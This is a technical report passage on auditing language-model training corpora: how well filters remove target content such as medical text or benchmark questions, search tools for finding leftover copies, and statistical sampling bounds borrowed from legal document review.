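The 1% of target documents that a filter misses may or may not be enough for a model to learn from. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, in which Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. The effect was smaller for smaller models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also found that filtering becomes more effective with scale, in language models of up to five billion parameters.

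Maiwald and colleagues attribute the growing gap between their filtered and unfiltered models to the unfiltered ones improving faster with size. A larger filtered model may therefore still learn more from the leftover documents than a smaller one, even as it falls further behind an unfiltered model of its own size.

Rathi and Radford also filtered individual tokens, hiding medical words and phrases while keeping the rest of each document. Their largest model then performed like an unfiltered one trained with less than a 7,000th of the computation. Much of the difference between this figure and the document filter's 30 probably comes from medical passages inside documents that the document filter let through. Rathi and Radford note the same effect in GPT-2, which learned some basic French from sentences quoted in a few of the English documents its developers had selected. An auditor who counts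 only documents that are mainly about the target topic would miss these passages.

To see how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their filter's token labels and trained new models. A small increase in the error rate weakened the filtering more when the filter was accurate than when it was already poor. They could compensate for a weak classifier by lowering its threshold so that it removed far more text, but the models then also lost some other knowledge.

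Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of missed documents more directly. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. When a filter let through even a small share of the Spanish stories, the model's Spanish improved quickly. This is partly because the full dataset held about 720 million Spanish tokens, so a filter with 99% recall still missed about seven million, or thousands of short stories.

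Spanish is an extreme case, because every leftover story teaches the same common words and grammar. Their Wikipedia experiment is closer to a real filter. Removing only the articles labelled as biology left the model with more knowledge of biology than removing those on medicine, chemistry and earth science as well. The model had evidently learned some biology from articles with other labels.

### Biological models and missing families

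The problem is clearer for developers of models trained on biological sequences, because public databases record which organism a sequence comes from. Maiwald and colleagues describe two examples. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes has since improved some of the abilities that the filter was meant to limit. But without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can tell how much the filter had reduced those abilities.

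Maiwald and colleagues compared narrow and broad filters by training their own versions of ESM-2, a family of protein models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries in the database. The broadest removed all viral proteins and similar sequences from other organisms, 4.8% of the entries. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but in the 650-million-parameter model it damaged predictions of viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. Predictions of other proteins hardly changed.

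The damage was also uneven. In a three-billion-parameter model, retroviruses alone accounted for about 78% of the total loss in predicting viral sequences among the families with enough data to compare. When the team removed only some virus families, the model predicted most of the others about as well as before. So a filter that misses a whole family may leave the model's knowledge of that family nearly intact, even if the filter's overall recall is high. Text filters may have the same weakness. Rathi and Radford spread their random errors across all medical topics, but a real filter that doesn't work on Russian text leaves all the Russian medical documents in the corpus. An auditor should therefore report recall for each subtopic and language, as well as overall.

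Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance almost completely. The computing cost rose with model size but stayed below 80 dollars for the largest model. Because the sequences are mostly public, removing them is a weaker safeguard than filtering out text documents that are hard to collect.

None of the text experiments above used models with more than seven billion parameters, and larger models generally learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might acquire a dangerous skill from the few documents that filters miss. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful training examples, in which the number of examples needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that filters work better at scale, because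 poisoning teaches a model one narrow response, while Rathi and Radford measured knowledge of all of medicine. A leftover document with one complete recipe could be closer to the poisoning case.

### How many leftover documents to accept

If a developer says it removed a personal identifier at someone's request, the corpus should contain no copies of it. A search can settle whether any remain, and the person has a complaint even if the model never repeats the identifier. No filter will catch every telephone number, so for claims about telephone numbers in general, it is reasonable to accept some isolated occurrences, but not a private number that appears in many documents. In *Mosaic Memory*, repeated passages left a clearer trace than single ones, but a model can show a trace of a text without being able to recite it, so this result doesn't establish how many copies of a ten-digit number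 a large model needs before it can repeat the number.

For a benchmark, the acceptable amount of leftover text depends on the score the developer wants to defend. If a test has 500 questions and the developer claims a lead of two points, ten memorised answers could account for the whole lead. A reasonable limit is no verbatim copies, and so few questions with reworded copies that the claim would still hold if the model had got all of them wrong. This limit covers only the effect on the copied questions themselves, but in the fine-tuning experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, semantic duplicates of some questions also raised scores on the others. The same number of duplicates scattered through trillions of pre-training tokens might have no measurable effect, so an auditor should be much stricter about fine-tuning data.

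Dangerous knowledge is the hardest case. Assuming that the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* had 98% recall on web pages and that 1% of the pre-training documents had target content, about 82,000 such documents would have stayed in the corpus, yet the models scored close to guessing. This suggests that a model of that size can train on a large amount of loosely related text without gaining much dangerous knowledge. A provisional standard would be at least 99% recall for each important kind of document and language, plus a targeted search that finds no complete set of instructions.

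A developer could replace the 99% with a measured figure by adapting a method from Shilov and colleagues. They trained a series of small models on clean data plus known amounts of target text and recorded how much each model learned. The tolerance would be the largest amount that leaves a model no better than one trained on clean data, minus a safety margin for larger models. The size of that margin would be a guess, because the text experiments used medicine, Spanish, general biology and harmless exam questions in place of dangerous knowledge, and the models were far smaller than the ones that worry regulators.

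## Searching a whole corpus for known items

If the content is a known item, such as a benchmark question, a news article or a particular person's telephone number, the auditor can write down exactly what to look for. A program can then check every document in the corpus for it, without needing a topic classifier.

If the list of items is fixed, a program can read the corpus once and compare each document with the stored list. If new items will keep arriving, it makes more sense to index the corpus, so that each later search takes seconds instead of another full pass.

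### One pass with a fixed list

The K2 Team's benchmark scan, published in November 2026, read the corpus once. The program split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and any accompanying passage, and stored a hash of every run of eight tokens. When it found one of these runs in a training document, it extended the match token by token. It then scored the overlap, giving rare runs more weight and requiring a closer match for short items. The team deleted every document that scored 0.85 or more for any of the 18 benchmarks it reports.

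*K2-Horizon* reports very low contamination rates, but these still amounted to 197,149 matches in 88,625 deleted documents. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, account for 84.6% of the matches. The scan found no matches for the 2025 questions of AIME, a mathematics competition, or for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These totals exclude another 12,616 matches in two collections that the team was still cleaning.

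About 172,000 of the matches scored 0.95 or higher, so most were nearly exact copies. The method is designed to find such copies, so the figure gives little indication of how many reworded ones remain. The translations it misses are a particular concern in this corpus because about 7% of the pre-training mixture is multilingual, and part of that is question-and-answer text machine-translated from English. An auditor should also check how many documents scored just below 0.85 and read some of them.

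### Exact search with a suffix array

A suffix array makes any phrase in a corpus quick to find. Take a corpus of five words, "the cat saw the dog". Reading from each word to the end gives five suffixes, which the program sorts alphabetically:

| Suffix | Starts at word |
|---|---|
| cat saw the dog | 2 |
| dog | 5 |
| saw the dog | 3 |
| the cat saw the dog | 1 |
| the dog | 4 |

The array holds only the positions 2, 5, 3, 1, 4. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so both occurrences of "the" are together at the end. To find "the dog", the program looks at the middle entry, determines which half of the list would contain the phrase, and repeats the step on that half. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, about 41 such steps lead to where the phrase would be. If the text at that entry begins with something else, the phrase occurs nowhere in the corpus.

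*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) built suffix arrays for four open corpora totaling five trillion tokens. Each token takes seven bytes, two for the token itself and five for its position in the array. Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one server with 128 processors and used 10 terabytes of disk. The system can count the occurrences of a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

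Larger corpora need more space, but any company that can afford to train on a corpus this large can afford the disks to index it. Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens, and most of the K2 models use a vocabulary of 250,624, so each token ID needs three bytes. An index of their 22-trillion-token corpus would then take about 176 terabytes.

An auditor who searches tokens instead of characters can miss copies of a telephone number if they search for only one tokenised version, because a tokeniser may split the number differently after a space than after a bracket.

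### A smaller index and what it found

*INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by indexing raw text, and made the index much smaller by using an FM-index, a structure from bioinformatics. For each suffix of the text, in sorted order, the index stores the character just before it. To find "cat", the program starts with the block of suffixes that begin with "t". It counts those preceded by "a" to locate the block for "at", then counts the suffixes in that block preceded by "c". To save space, the index gives frequent characters short codes and keeps only every 32nd position of the suffix array, since the program can work out the others when needed. The program can also rebuild the original text from the stored characters, so it needs no separate copy of the corpus.

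The resulting index is 44% of the size of the corpus, whereas an ordinary suffix array would be several times larger than the corpus. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes in about 50 days on a single server, and estimate that 75 servers could have done it in 19 hours. Jiacheng Liu's doctoral thesis, *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (2025), describes the index after it had grown to cover 83 terabytes of text. Compression makes searches slower, and counting a string of 1,000 characters took between 8 and 25 seconds in the larger collections.

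Xu and colleagues used the index to search for the test questions from 24 benchmarks. They split each question or reading passage into overlapping 50-character strings and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared somewhere in the corpus. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for five benchmarks in two training corpora and two consecutive crawls from early 2025.

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | Next crawl |
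|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The contamination rate for SQuAD rose from 2.7% to 33% between one crawl and the next, so a clean result for one crawl doesn't show that another is clean. In small benchmarks, a few questions can also change the percentage a lot. The 10% for AIME is three questions out of 30.

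Most of the matches were real. A language model that reviewed the dirty items in DCLM-baseline found the question and the correct answer together, in the benchmark's own format, in 82.6% of cases. It judged about 1% to be coincidences, such as a line of dialogue that happened to be "Where do you buy vegetables?". The zeros are harder to interpret because the search is case-sensitive, and a change of capitals or an extra comma prevents a match for every 50-character string that contains it. A question with half of its strings in the corpus would also count as zero in this table, although the researchers list such items separately as "suspicious".

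### Allowing for changed words

A search of the whole corpus can find text even after small edits. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) combines a suffix array with embeddings of single words. For the query "olympics gold medal", the program lists words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It extends each one with words similar to "gold", discards every phrase that does not occur, and does the same for "medal". Discarding phrases early keeps the number of combinations manageable. The program also allows for added or missing words, with a smaller penalty for words like "the" that carry little information. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, with an index of 21.6 terabytes, 95% of the test searches finished within 0.28 seconds.

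The team then checked 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338 of them, and the softer search flagged another 36. The researchers read all 36 by hand and found that 29 were real matches. Of these, 18 had slightly different wording, such as an added or missing comma, and 11 were the same problem with different numbers. For example, one benchmark question asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The corpus contains the same question with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by the solution.

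The program compares texts word by word, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States" or detect a completely rewritten question. Its results therefore don't show that reworded questions are rare. Spiesberger and colleagues compared passages by meaning in a different corpus and found a semantic duplicate of every MBPP question.

### Bloom filters

A developer may refuse to give outsiders a searchable index, because anyone who has it can reconstruct the corpus. A Bloom filter lets outsiders check strings without receiving the text. It begins as a long row of zeros. For each string in the corpus, several hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the program sets those positions to one. To check a string, the program computes its positions again. If any of them is still zero, the string is not in the corpus. If all of them are ones, the string is probably in the corpus, but other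 strings may have set the same positions by coincidence.

*Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) presents a Bloom filter for The Pile that takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the corpus, and gives a false positive for one in a thousand absent strings. *StarCoder* (2023) describes a similar filter for the training data of an open code-writing model. The filter is online, so anyone can check whether the data included a piece of code.

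To save space, these filters store only consecutive, non-overlapping pieces of 50 characters. The query program tries every 50-character window of the item, and any copied passage of at least 99 characters always contains a complete stored piece. A shorter passage may cross the boundary between two pieces without containing either one in full. A sentence of 60 characters contains a complete piece in only 11 of the 50 possible alignments, so the filter would miss a single copy of it 78% of the time. The filter can't find a telephone number on its own because the number is shorter than 50 characters.

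False positives also accumulate across the windows in a question. A 150-character question has 101 windows, so it has about a 10% chance of at least one false match even if it is absent. In a list of 1,000 absent questions, around 100 would appear to be present. An auditor can remove nearly all of these by requiring two matches exactly 50 characters apart, but this rule is reliable only for copied passages of at least 149 characters.

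The developer builds the filter, and an outsider cannot tell from its bits whether the whole corpus went into it. Finding no match is therefore weak evidence that an item is absent from the corpus unless there is separate proof that nothing was left out, for instance through a cryptographic commitment.

### MinHash and the near-duplicates it misses

MinHash is the usual way to find near-duplicates in a large corpus. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, used a typical version to deduplicate Arabic, Turkish and Hindi web text. They broke each document into overlapping runs of five characters. A hash function gave every run a number, and the program kept the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 112 hash functions gave each document a signature of 112 numbers, and the share of positions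 where two signatures match estimates how similar the documents are.

Comparing all the signatures with each other would take too long. The 410 million pre-training documents in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, form about 84 quadrillion pairs. The program therefore cuts every signature into b bands of r numbers, and considers two documents only if all r numbers agree in at least one band. For a pair with similarity s, the numbers in a given band all agree with probability sʳ, so the program finds the pair with probability

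1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

Alrashed and Orabona use 14 bands of eight numbers. The table compares this with two other settings.

| Similarity of the pair | 14 bands of 8 | 8 bands of 8 | 28 bands of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.96% | 98.9% | over 99.99% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 77% | over 99.99% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 38% | 99.95% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 3% | 84% |

At the next stage, Alrashed and Orabona keep a pair only if its similarity, estimated from the full signatures, is above 0.8. With 112 numbers per signature, that estimate has a standard error of almost 0.04, so the program can reject a pair whose true similarity is 0.82.

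Few developers state these losses. Kocur (2026) is an exception, reporting the 77% and 99% in the table for *Wieszcz-XIX*, a corpus of Polish text printed before 1919 that was deduplicated using eight bands of eight numbers. Kocur also describes misses that no choice of bands would fix. A clean transcription of a book and an automatic scan full of misread letters share too few runs of words to match. When Kocur tested 2,944 of the deduplicated documents for partial overlap, 180 (about 6%) were at least half contained in the rest of the corpus.

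Partial overlap is a serious problem for an auditor with a list of items to find. If a 5,000-word page quotes a 500-word article in full, the similarity between the two is only about 0.1, and MinHash will almost certainly miss it. The auditor has to cut the documents into overlapping passages about as long as the item before comparing them.

An auditor can avoid the losses from banding by comparing every item with every document. Bands are necessary when a developer compares every document with every other, but an auditor with 1,000 items and 410 million documents has 410 billion signature comparisons to make, which is feasible on ordinary servers. If that is still too much computation, 28 bands of four numbers use the same signatures and miss far fewer pairs, but produce more false candidates to check.

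### Searching by meaning

To find paraphrases, an auditor can compute an embedding of every passage in the corpus and look for those closest to each item's embedding. Comparing each item with every passage is slow, so most systems use an approximate index, which examines only part of the collection.

The K2 Team's search index covers four billion passages of up to 128 tokens, but a search can miss some of them. The passages are sorted into 4,096 clusters, and each query searches only 256. The index also compresses each embedding from 768 numbers to 16 bytes, which reduces about 12 terabytes of data to 64 gigabytes. One machine with eight graphics processors can answer about 19 queries a second. The team built the index to collect source material for synthetic documents, where a missed passage does no harm, but in an audit that passage may be the only copy of the target item.

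The standard measure of this loss is the index's recall, the share of the truly closest passages that it returns. (This is narrower than a filter's recall, which counts all documents with the target content.) An index's recall varies widely. *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins* (Herman, 2026) describes a modern embedding model that keeps only 14% of its true results with one common type of index. It also cites experiments with another popular type, in which recall shifted by up to 12 percentage points, partly because of the order in which the passages were added.

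An index with perfect recall would still miss any passage that the embedding model places too far from the query. Kuffo, Tsakalidou and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Recall for Vector Search*, separate this failure from the index's own misses. They ran 250 questions on 8.8 million documents and had a language model judge which of the 100 truly closest documents were relevant. The index returned 86% of the closest documents but 93% of the relevant ones, so ordinary recall understated how well it found relevant documents. For questions with fewer than 20 relevant documents, the usual situation for an auditor looking for a few leftover copies, it returned 90% of the relevant ones. None of these figures counts relevant documents that the embedding model placed outside the 100 closest.

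The two losses compound. If the embedding model places 80% of the paraphrases close enough to the item, and the index returns 95% of those, the search finds 76% of the paraphrases. A better index could raise this to 80% at most.

*SOLO* (Chávez, October 2026) describes how to calculate an index's recall without searching it. The index uses a random 2% of the stored embeddings as landmarks and keeps a ranked list of the nearest landmarks for every embedding. A search finds the landmarks nearest to the query and compares the query with every embedding that has one of them on its list. Apart from ties, it finds a true neighbour exactly when that neighbour and the query share a landmark. Recall can therefore be calculated by finding the true neighbours of a sample of queries with a slow, exhaustive search, then counting how many share a landmark with their query. On 100 million web passages,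 the calculated recall matched the measured recall to within 0.0001, even when recall was as low as 77%.

This certificate covers average recall over queries like those in the sample. An index with a certified recall of 99% can still miss every copy of one particular question, and Chávez found that misses cluster in difficult queries. A different kind of query needs a new certificate, and no certificate measures the quality of the embedding model. Certification also saves no work for a short list. Chávez used samples of 10,000 queries, and an auditor could search exhaustively for 10,000 items with the same effort. The certificate would be more useful for a permanent index that handles many similar requests, such as those from writers asking whether their articles are in the corpus.

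Planted documents can test a full semantic search as well as measure a filter's recall. The auditor adds human-written paraphrases to the corpus and counts how many the search finds. This measures the combined losses from the embedding model and the index.

### Scanning for working passwords

Passwords and access keys are an unusual case because nobody has a list of them, but many have a recognisable format, and a program can check whether each one works. In June 2026 the security firm Truffle Security published a scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face, the site where most open training data is kept. The firm searched 187 million files and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*). The credentials included 349 tokens for GitHub, the software-sharing site, 223 of which allowed the holder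 to change code.

These figures come from the firm itself, which makes the scanning software. But trying each credential is a much stronger check than matching a pattern, because a key that opens an account is certainly real, while many strings that look like telephone numbers are something else. Ayrey says the firm looked only at descriptive data, such as the size of a database, and did not read the contents.

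The scan is weaker evidence of absence because it leaves out keys that no longer work, even though they are still in the data, and finds only the formats that the software recognises. It also does not show which of these public datasets any particular model was trained on. It does show that a search can be run at very large scale, since it covered 7.6 petabytes, over 90 times the 83 terabytes in the infini-gram mini index.

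Someone at a Brazilian lending company pasted code containing one of the working keys into a chatbot. The conversation became part of a public dataset of chats and was then copied into other datasets about 18 times. A developer who removed the original dataset could easily have kept one of the copies.

### Items that nobody can share

Some lists cannot be given to an auditor or a developer. Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest example, since possessing them is a crime. Trusted organisations that may lawfully handle the images share hashes of them with selected partners, who can search for files with matching hashes without seeing the images.

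The German non-profit LAION used such lists to repair LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.8 billion links to web images, with captions. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links to known or likely abuse images in it, and LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) explains that LAION had computed hashes of the original images in early 2023 for a different purpose. It compared these with 16.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with another 3,114 hashes from Thiel. LAION removed 2,236 links that matched, without opening any of them.

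The number of matches depends heavily on which list is used. The two organisations' 16.2 million hashes produced at most 1,147 matches, while Thiel's 3,114 produced 1,714. So at least 1,089 of the 2,236 links, almost half, matched only Thiel's list. Either the organisations did not have these images, or they had them as slightly different files. An ordinary hash changes completely when someone resizes an image or saves it again, so the search finds only identical files. LAION therefore limits its claim to material that its partners knew of by July 2024.

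LAION also had to avoid revealing which links led to illegal images. If it had removed only those 2,236 links, anyone could have found them by comparing the old dataset with the new one. But it also removed about 65 million other entries that an automatic classifier and a keyword filter had marked as suspicious, so the illegal links are hidden among them. The same concern applies to dangerous knowledge. The K2 Team could safely log every line it deleted for matching a benchmark, but a public log of deleted weapons research would show readers which documents to look for.

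Hash lists could protect other sensitive items too. The owner of a secret benchmark could give a developer hashes of the eight-token runs in its questions, and the developer would learn the wording only where the corpus already contained it. Telephone numbers are less suitable because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a computer can hash them all and recover the numbers on the list. The organisation that holds the numbers would have to run the search itself or use hashes that depend on a secret key.

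### What "no match" proves

Suppose an auditor searches a corpus for Paul's newspaper article in each of these ways and finds nothing. The searches support quite different conclusions, even if the auditor has the complete corpus and every program works as intended.

| Method | What the auditor can conclude | A copy that could still be there |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix array or FM-index | The exact strings searched for occur nowhere | One with different capitals or a missing comma in each string |
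| Scan for eight-token runs | No document scores above the threshold for shared wording | A paraphrase, a translation or a short excerpt |
| Word-by-word soft search | No phrase matches with similar words in a similar order | One with rewritten sentences |
| Bloom filter | None of the stored 50-character pieces occurs in the article | An excerpt of fewer than 99 characters |
| MinHash with 14 bands of 8 | Probably no document is a near-duplicate of the whole article | The full article inside a much longer page |
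| Approximate embedding search | The passages that the index returned do not contain the article | A passage that the index skipped or the embedding model misplaced |
| List of file hashes | No file is identical to a listed file | The same article saved with one character changed |

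## Auditing a corpus by random sampling

None of these searches can verify that a topic such as dangerous biology is absent, because nobody can list every passage that would fall under it. The auditor instead has to read a random sample of the retained corpus and calculate how many documents on the topic the rest could contain.

### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of the retained documents hold target content. A randomly chosen document is then clean with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who finds nothing in n documents can't conclude that p is zero, but a high p would have made that result unlikely. The usual 95% bound is the prevalence at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

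(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A sample of 300 clean documents bounds the prevalence at 1%, and a sample of 3,000 bounds it at 0.1%. The 95% confidence level describes the method rather than the particular corpus. An auditor who always uses this method will state a bound that is too low in at most 5% of audits.

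The size of the corpus does not appear in this formula. Three hundred clean documents support the same statement about prevalence whether the corpus has a million documents or ten billion, but the same prevalence means far more leftover documents in the larger one. In a retained corpus of a billion documents, 30,000 clean documents bound the prevalence at 0.01%, which still allows up to 100,000 leftovers. To rule out m or more leftovers among N documents, the auditor needs a clean sample of about

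N × (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

documents. The table applies this to a billion documents and adds the working time for people who read one document a minute, 2,000 hours a year.

| Leftovers to rule out | Clean documents needed | Years of work for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 30,000 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 or more | 300,000 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 or more | 3 million | 25 |
| 100 or more | 29.5 million | 246 |
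| 10 or more | 259 million | 2,160 |
| Even one | 950 million | 7,900 |

An auditor has to read a random 95% of the corpus to rule out even one remaining document of the target content with 95% confidence, because the chance of missing a single document equals the share of the corpus left unread.

If the sample contains target documents, the auditor can still calculate a bound by the same reasoning. The bound is the prevalence at which a sample would contain that many hits or fewer only 5% of the time. It rises from 3/n with no hits to about 4.7/n with one, 6.3/n with two and 10.5/n with five. A single hit among 30,000 documents therefore raises the upper limit on target documents left in a corpus of a billion from 100,000 to about 158,000. Statisticians call such bounds exact, meaning that the stated confidence holds for any sample size and any true prevalence, though the bounds are often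 slightly higher than necessary.

### Why the auditor has to read what the filter kept

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that an audit cannot work by reading only the documents that the filter removed, although target content is common there and the audit would take less effort. They study any process in which a filter selects documents and people examine only those, and they call the rest the "excluded pool". That name is misleading for a training corpus, because the filter selects documents for deletion and the model trains on the others, so the excluded pool is the retained corpus.

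An auditor who reads only removed documents cannot usefully bound the amount of target content in the retained corpus. For any corpus, there could be a second one with the same removed documents but with target content in every retained document. The auditor would see the same documents in both cases and have to report the same bound. That bound must be 100% to be correct for the second corpus, so it is useless for the first. A developer who publishes detailed figures about the documents it deleted has therefore given no evidence about the ones it missed.

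Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also worked out how many retained documents an auditor has to read. Suppose somebody hides m target documents at random among N retained ones. An auditor who reads T retained documents has at most an mT/N chance of finding a target, and otherwise sees exactly what a clean corpus would have shown. To approve clean corpora reliably and rarely approve one with m target documents, the auditor has to make that chance large, so T must be of the order of N/m.

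An auditor who may wrongly approve 5% of corpora with m leftovers and wrongly refuse 5% of clean ones must read at least 0.9 × N/m documents on average, where N is the number of documents in the corpus. Ruling out a thousand leftovers in a billion documents therefore takes at least 900,000 documents on average, compared with 3 million for a plain random sample. A better design could save at most about 70% of the reading at these error rates. The proof covers auditors who choose each document based on earlier ones, even if they also read everything the filter removed.

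This minimum applies to an auditor who assumes nothing about where the leftovers are and can recognise them only by reading.

### A small missed share can hide poor recall

Even if few target documents remain, the filter may have missed a large share of them. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 1% of all documents are target documents, and an audit shows that the ones the filter missed make up at most 0.5% of the collection. The filter may therefore have missed half of the target documents, a recall of only 50%.

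In a web corpus, target content may be much rarer than 1%. If 100,000 documents in a billion held dangerous biology and a developer deleted none of them, a random audit of 30,000 documents would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. At that prevalence, a filter with 99% recall leaves 1,000 target documents, and ruling out more than that takes labelling about 3 million documents. A test with 300 planted documents takes far less work, but a random sample also covers kinds of target content that nobody thought to plant.

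To put a lower bound on recall itself, the auditor needs a second sample, this time from the removed documents, to estimate how much target content the filter caught. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through a collection of 100,000 sentences from which a filter selects 30,000. Readers find no relevant sentence in a sample of 300 from the other 70,000, so the filter missed at most 853. In a sample of 500 selected sentences, 100 are relevant, so the filter caught at least 4,983. Recall is therefore at least

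4,983 / (4,983 + 853) ≈ 85%,

with 95% confidence in the two bounds together. A single relevant sentence among the 300 would have raised the bound on misses to 1,287 and lowered the recall figure to 79%. For a training corpus, this design works only if the developer has kept the documents it deleted, or at least a random sample of them.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have dealt with the same problem for years. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of millions, and software helps decide which ones people review. The other side wants to know what the software missed, and one common check, the elusion test, is to read a random sample of the discarded documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant, which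 corresponds to prevalence in a retained corpus. Courts have penalised parties for missing their stated targets.

Small samples tend to make a search look better than it is. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which a search returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it doesn't return. True recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search returned, is 25%, but estimates based on random samples of 100 documents from each group average 31%. About one time in twenty, the sample of unreturned documents contains no relevant ones, and the estimate is 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search this way have a reason to keep the sample small, because a larger one is more likely to include a relevant document that the search missed.

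Reporting a confidence interval removes that incentive only if the formula works for rare content. Legal reviewers had been using a formula based on the normal distribution. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, its 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average. When the sample of discarded documents contained no hits, the formula gave a recall of 100% with no margin of error, and in one real evaluation it gave an upper limit of 107%. For that evaluation, Webber's recommended method estimated recall at 78%, with an interval from 45% to 93%. This method achieves 95% coverage on average over many cases, but an auditor who distrusts the developer should prefer the exact bounds, whose stated coverage holds in every case.

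In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) object to sellers of legal search software advertising a margin of error of five percentage points from a sample of 385 documents. That margin applies to the share of all documents that are relevant, and the margin for recall is several times larger. If 1% of documents are relevant, a sample of 385 contains about four of them, which is too few to give a useful estimate of recall. They conclude that such samples may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

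### Why tests that allow no hits often fail good filters

In the strictest elusion test, a search passes only if the sample contains no relevant documents. According to Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, reviewers can use this test to show that recall is at least 70% by reading about 12/ρ documents, where ρ is the prevalence of relevant documents in the whole collection. To estimate recall to within five percentage points, they need to read about 400/ρ. But this test often rejects good searches. By Dimm's formula, a search with 90% recall passes only 29% of the time, and recall has to exceed 94% before a search is more likely to pass than fail.

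A corpus audit that allows no hits can reject a corpus with only a few leftover documents. If an auditor reads 3 million of a billion documents and allows no hits, the audit will reject a corpus with 1,000 leftovers 95% of the time, one with 500 leftovers 78% of the time, and one with 100 leftovers 26% of the time. If the auditor instead reads 6.3 million documents and allows up to two hits, the audit still rejects a corpus with 1,000 leftovers 95% of the time, but rejects one with 100 leftovers only 3% of the time. A developer who expects a few leftovers should therefore ask for the larger sample and the two-hit allowance before the audit begins.

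Dimm proposes increasing the sample in stages. In an example that separates recall above 80% from recall below 70%, reviewers read random documents from the whole collection until they have 25 relevant ones. They accept the search if it had found at least 24 of these and reject it if it had found 14 or fewer. Otherwise they continue to 50 relevant documents, then 100, 200 and finally 400, with limits for each stage that keep the total risk of a wrong decision small. This typically takes 100/ρ to 200/ρ documents, where ρ is the prevalence of relevant documents, and as few as 25/ρ for a very good search. In a web corpus with a prevalence of 0.01%, reviewers would have to read about 250,000 documents to complete even the first stage.

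### Readers who miss things

These figures all assume that readers recognise target content whenever they see it. For readers who recognise only some of it, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide their bound by the readers' sensitivity, the share of target documents that they recognise. At a sensitivity of 80%, the bound from 30,000 clean documents rises from 100,000 to 125,000 target documents in a billion. To restore the original bound, the auditor has to read 30,000 / 0.8 = 37,500 documents.

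Where the definition is vague, sensitivity may be well below 80%. Grossman and Cormack regard 65% recall and 65% precision as a good result for a legal search, because an expert who read the entire collection would score about the same when judged by a second expert. They suggest that a majority vote of three experts might reach 75%. Experts would probably disagree at least as often about the line between a biology course and a recipe, so the auditor should test the readers on the written definition before the audit.

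False alarms only add hits, so they can't make the bound too low, but they can make a clean corpus fail. A reader who wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000 would report about 3,000 hits in a sample of 3 million. A more expert reader then has to check them all, and any real hit the second reader dismisses lowers the two readers' combined sensitivity. Dimm warns that when the test allows no hits, a decision about one borderline document can turn a failure into a pass.

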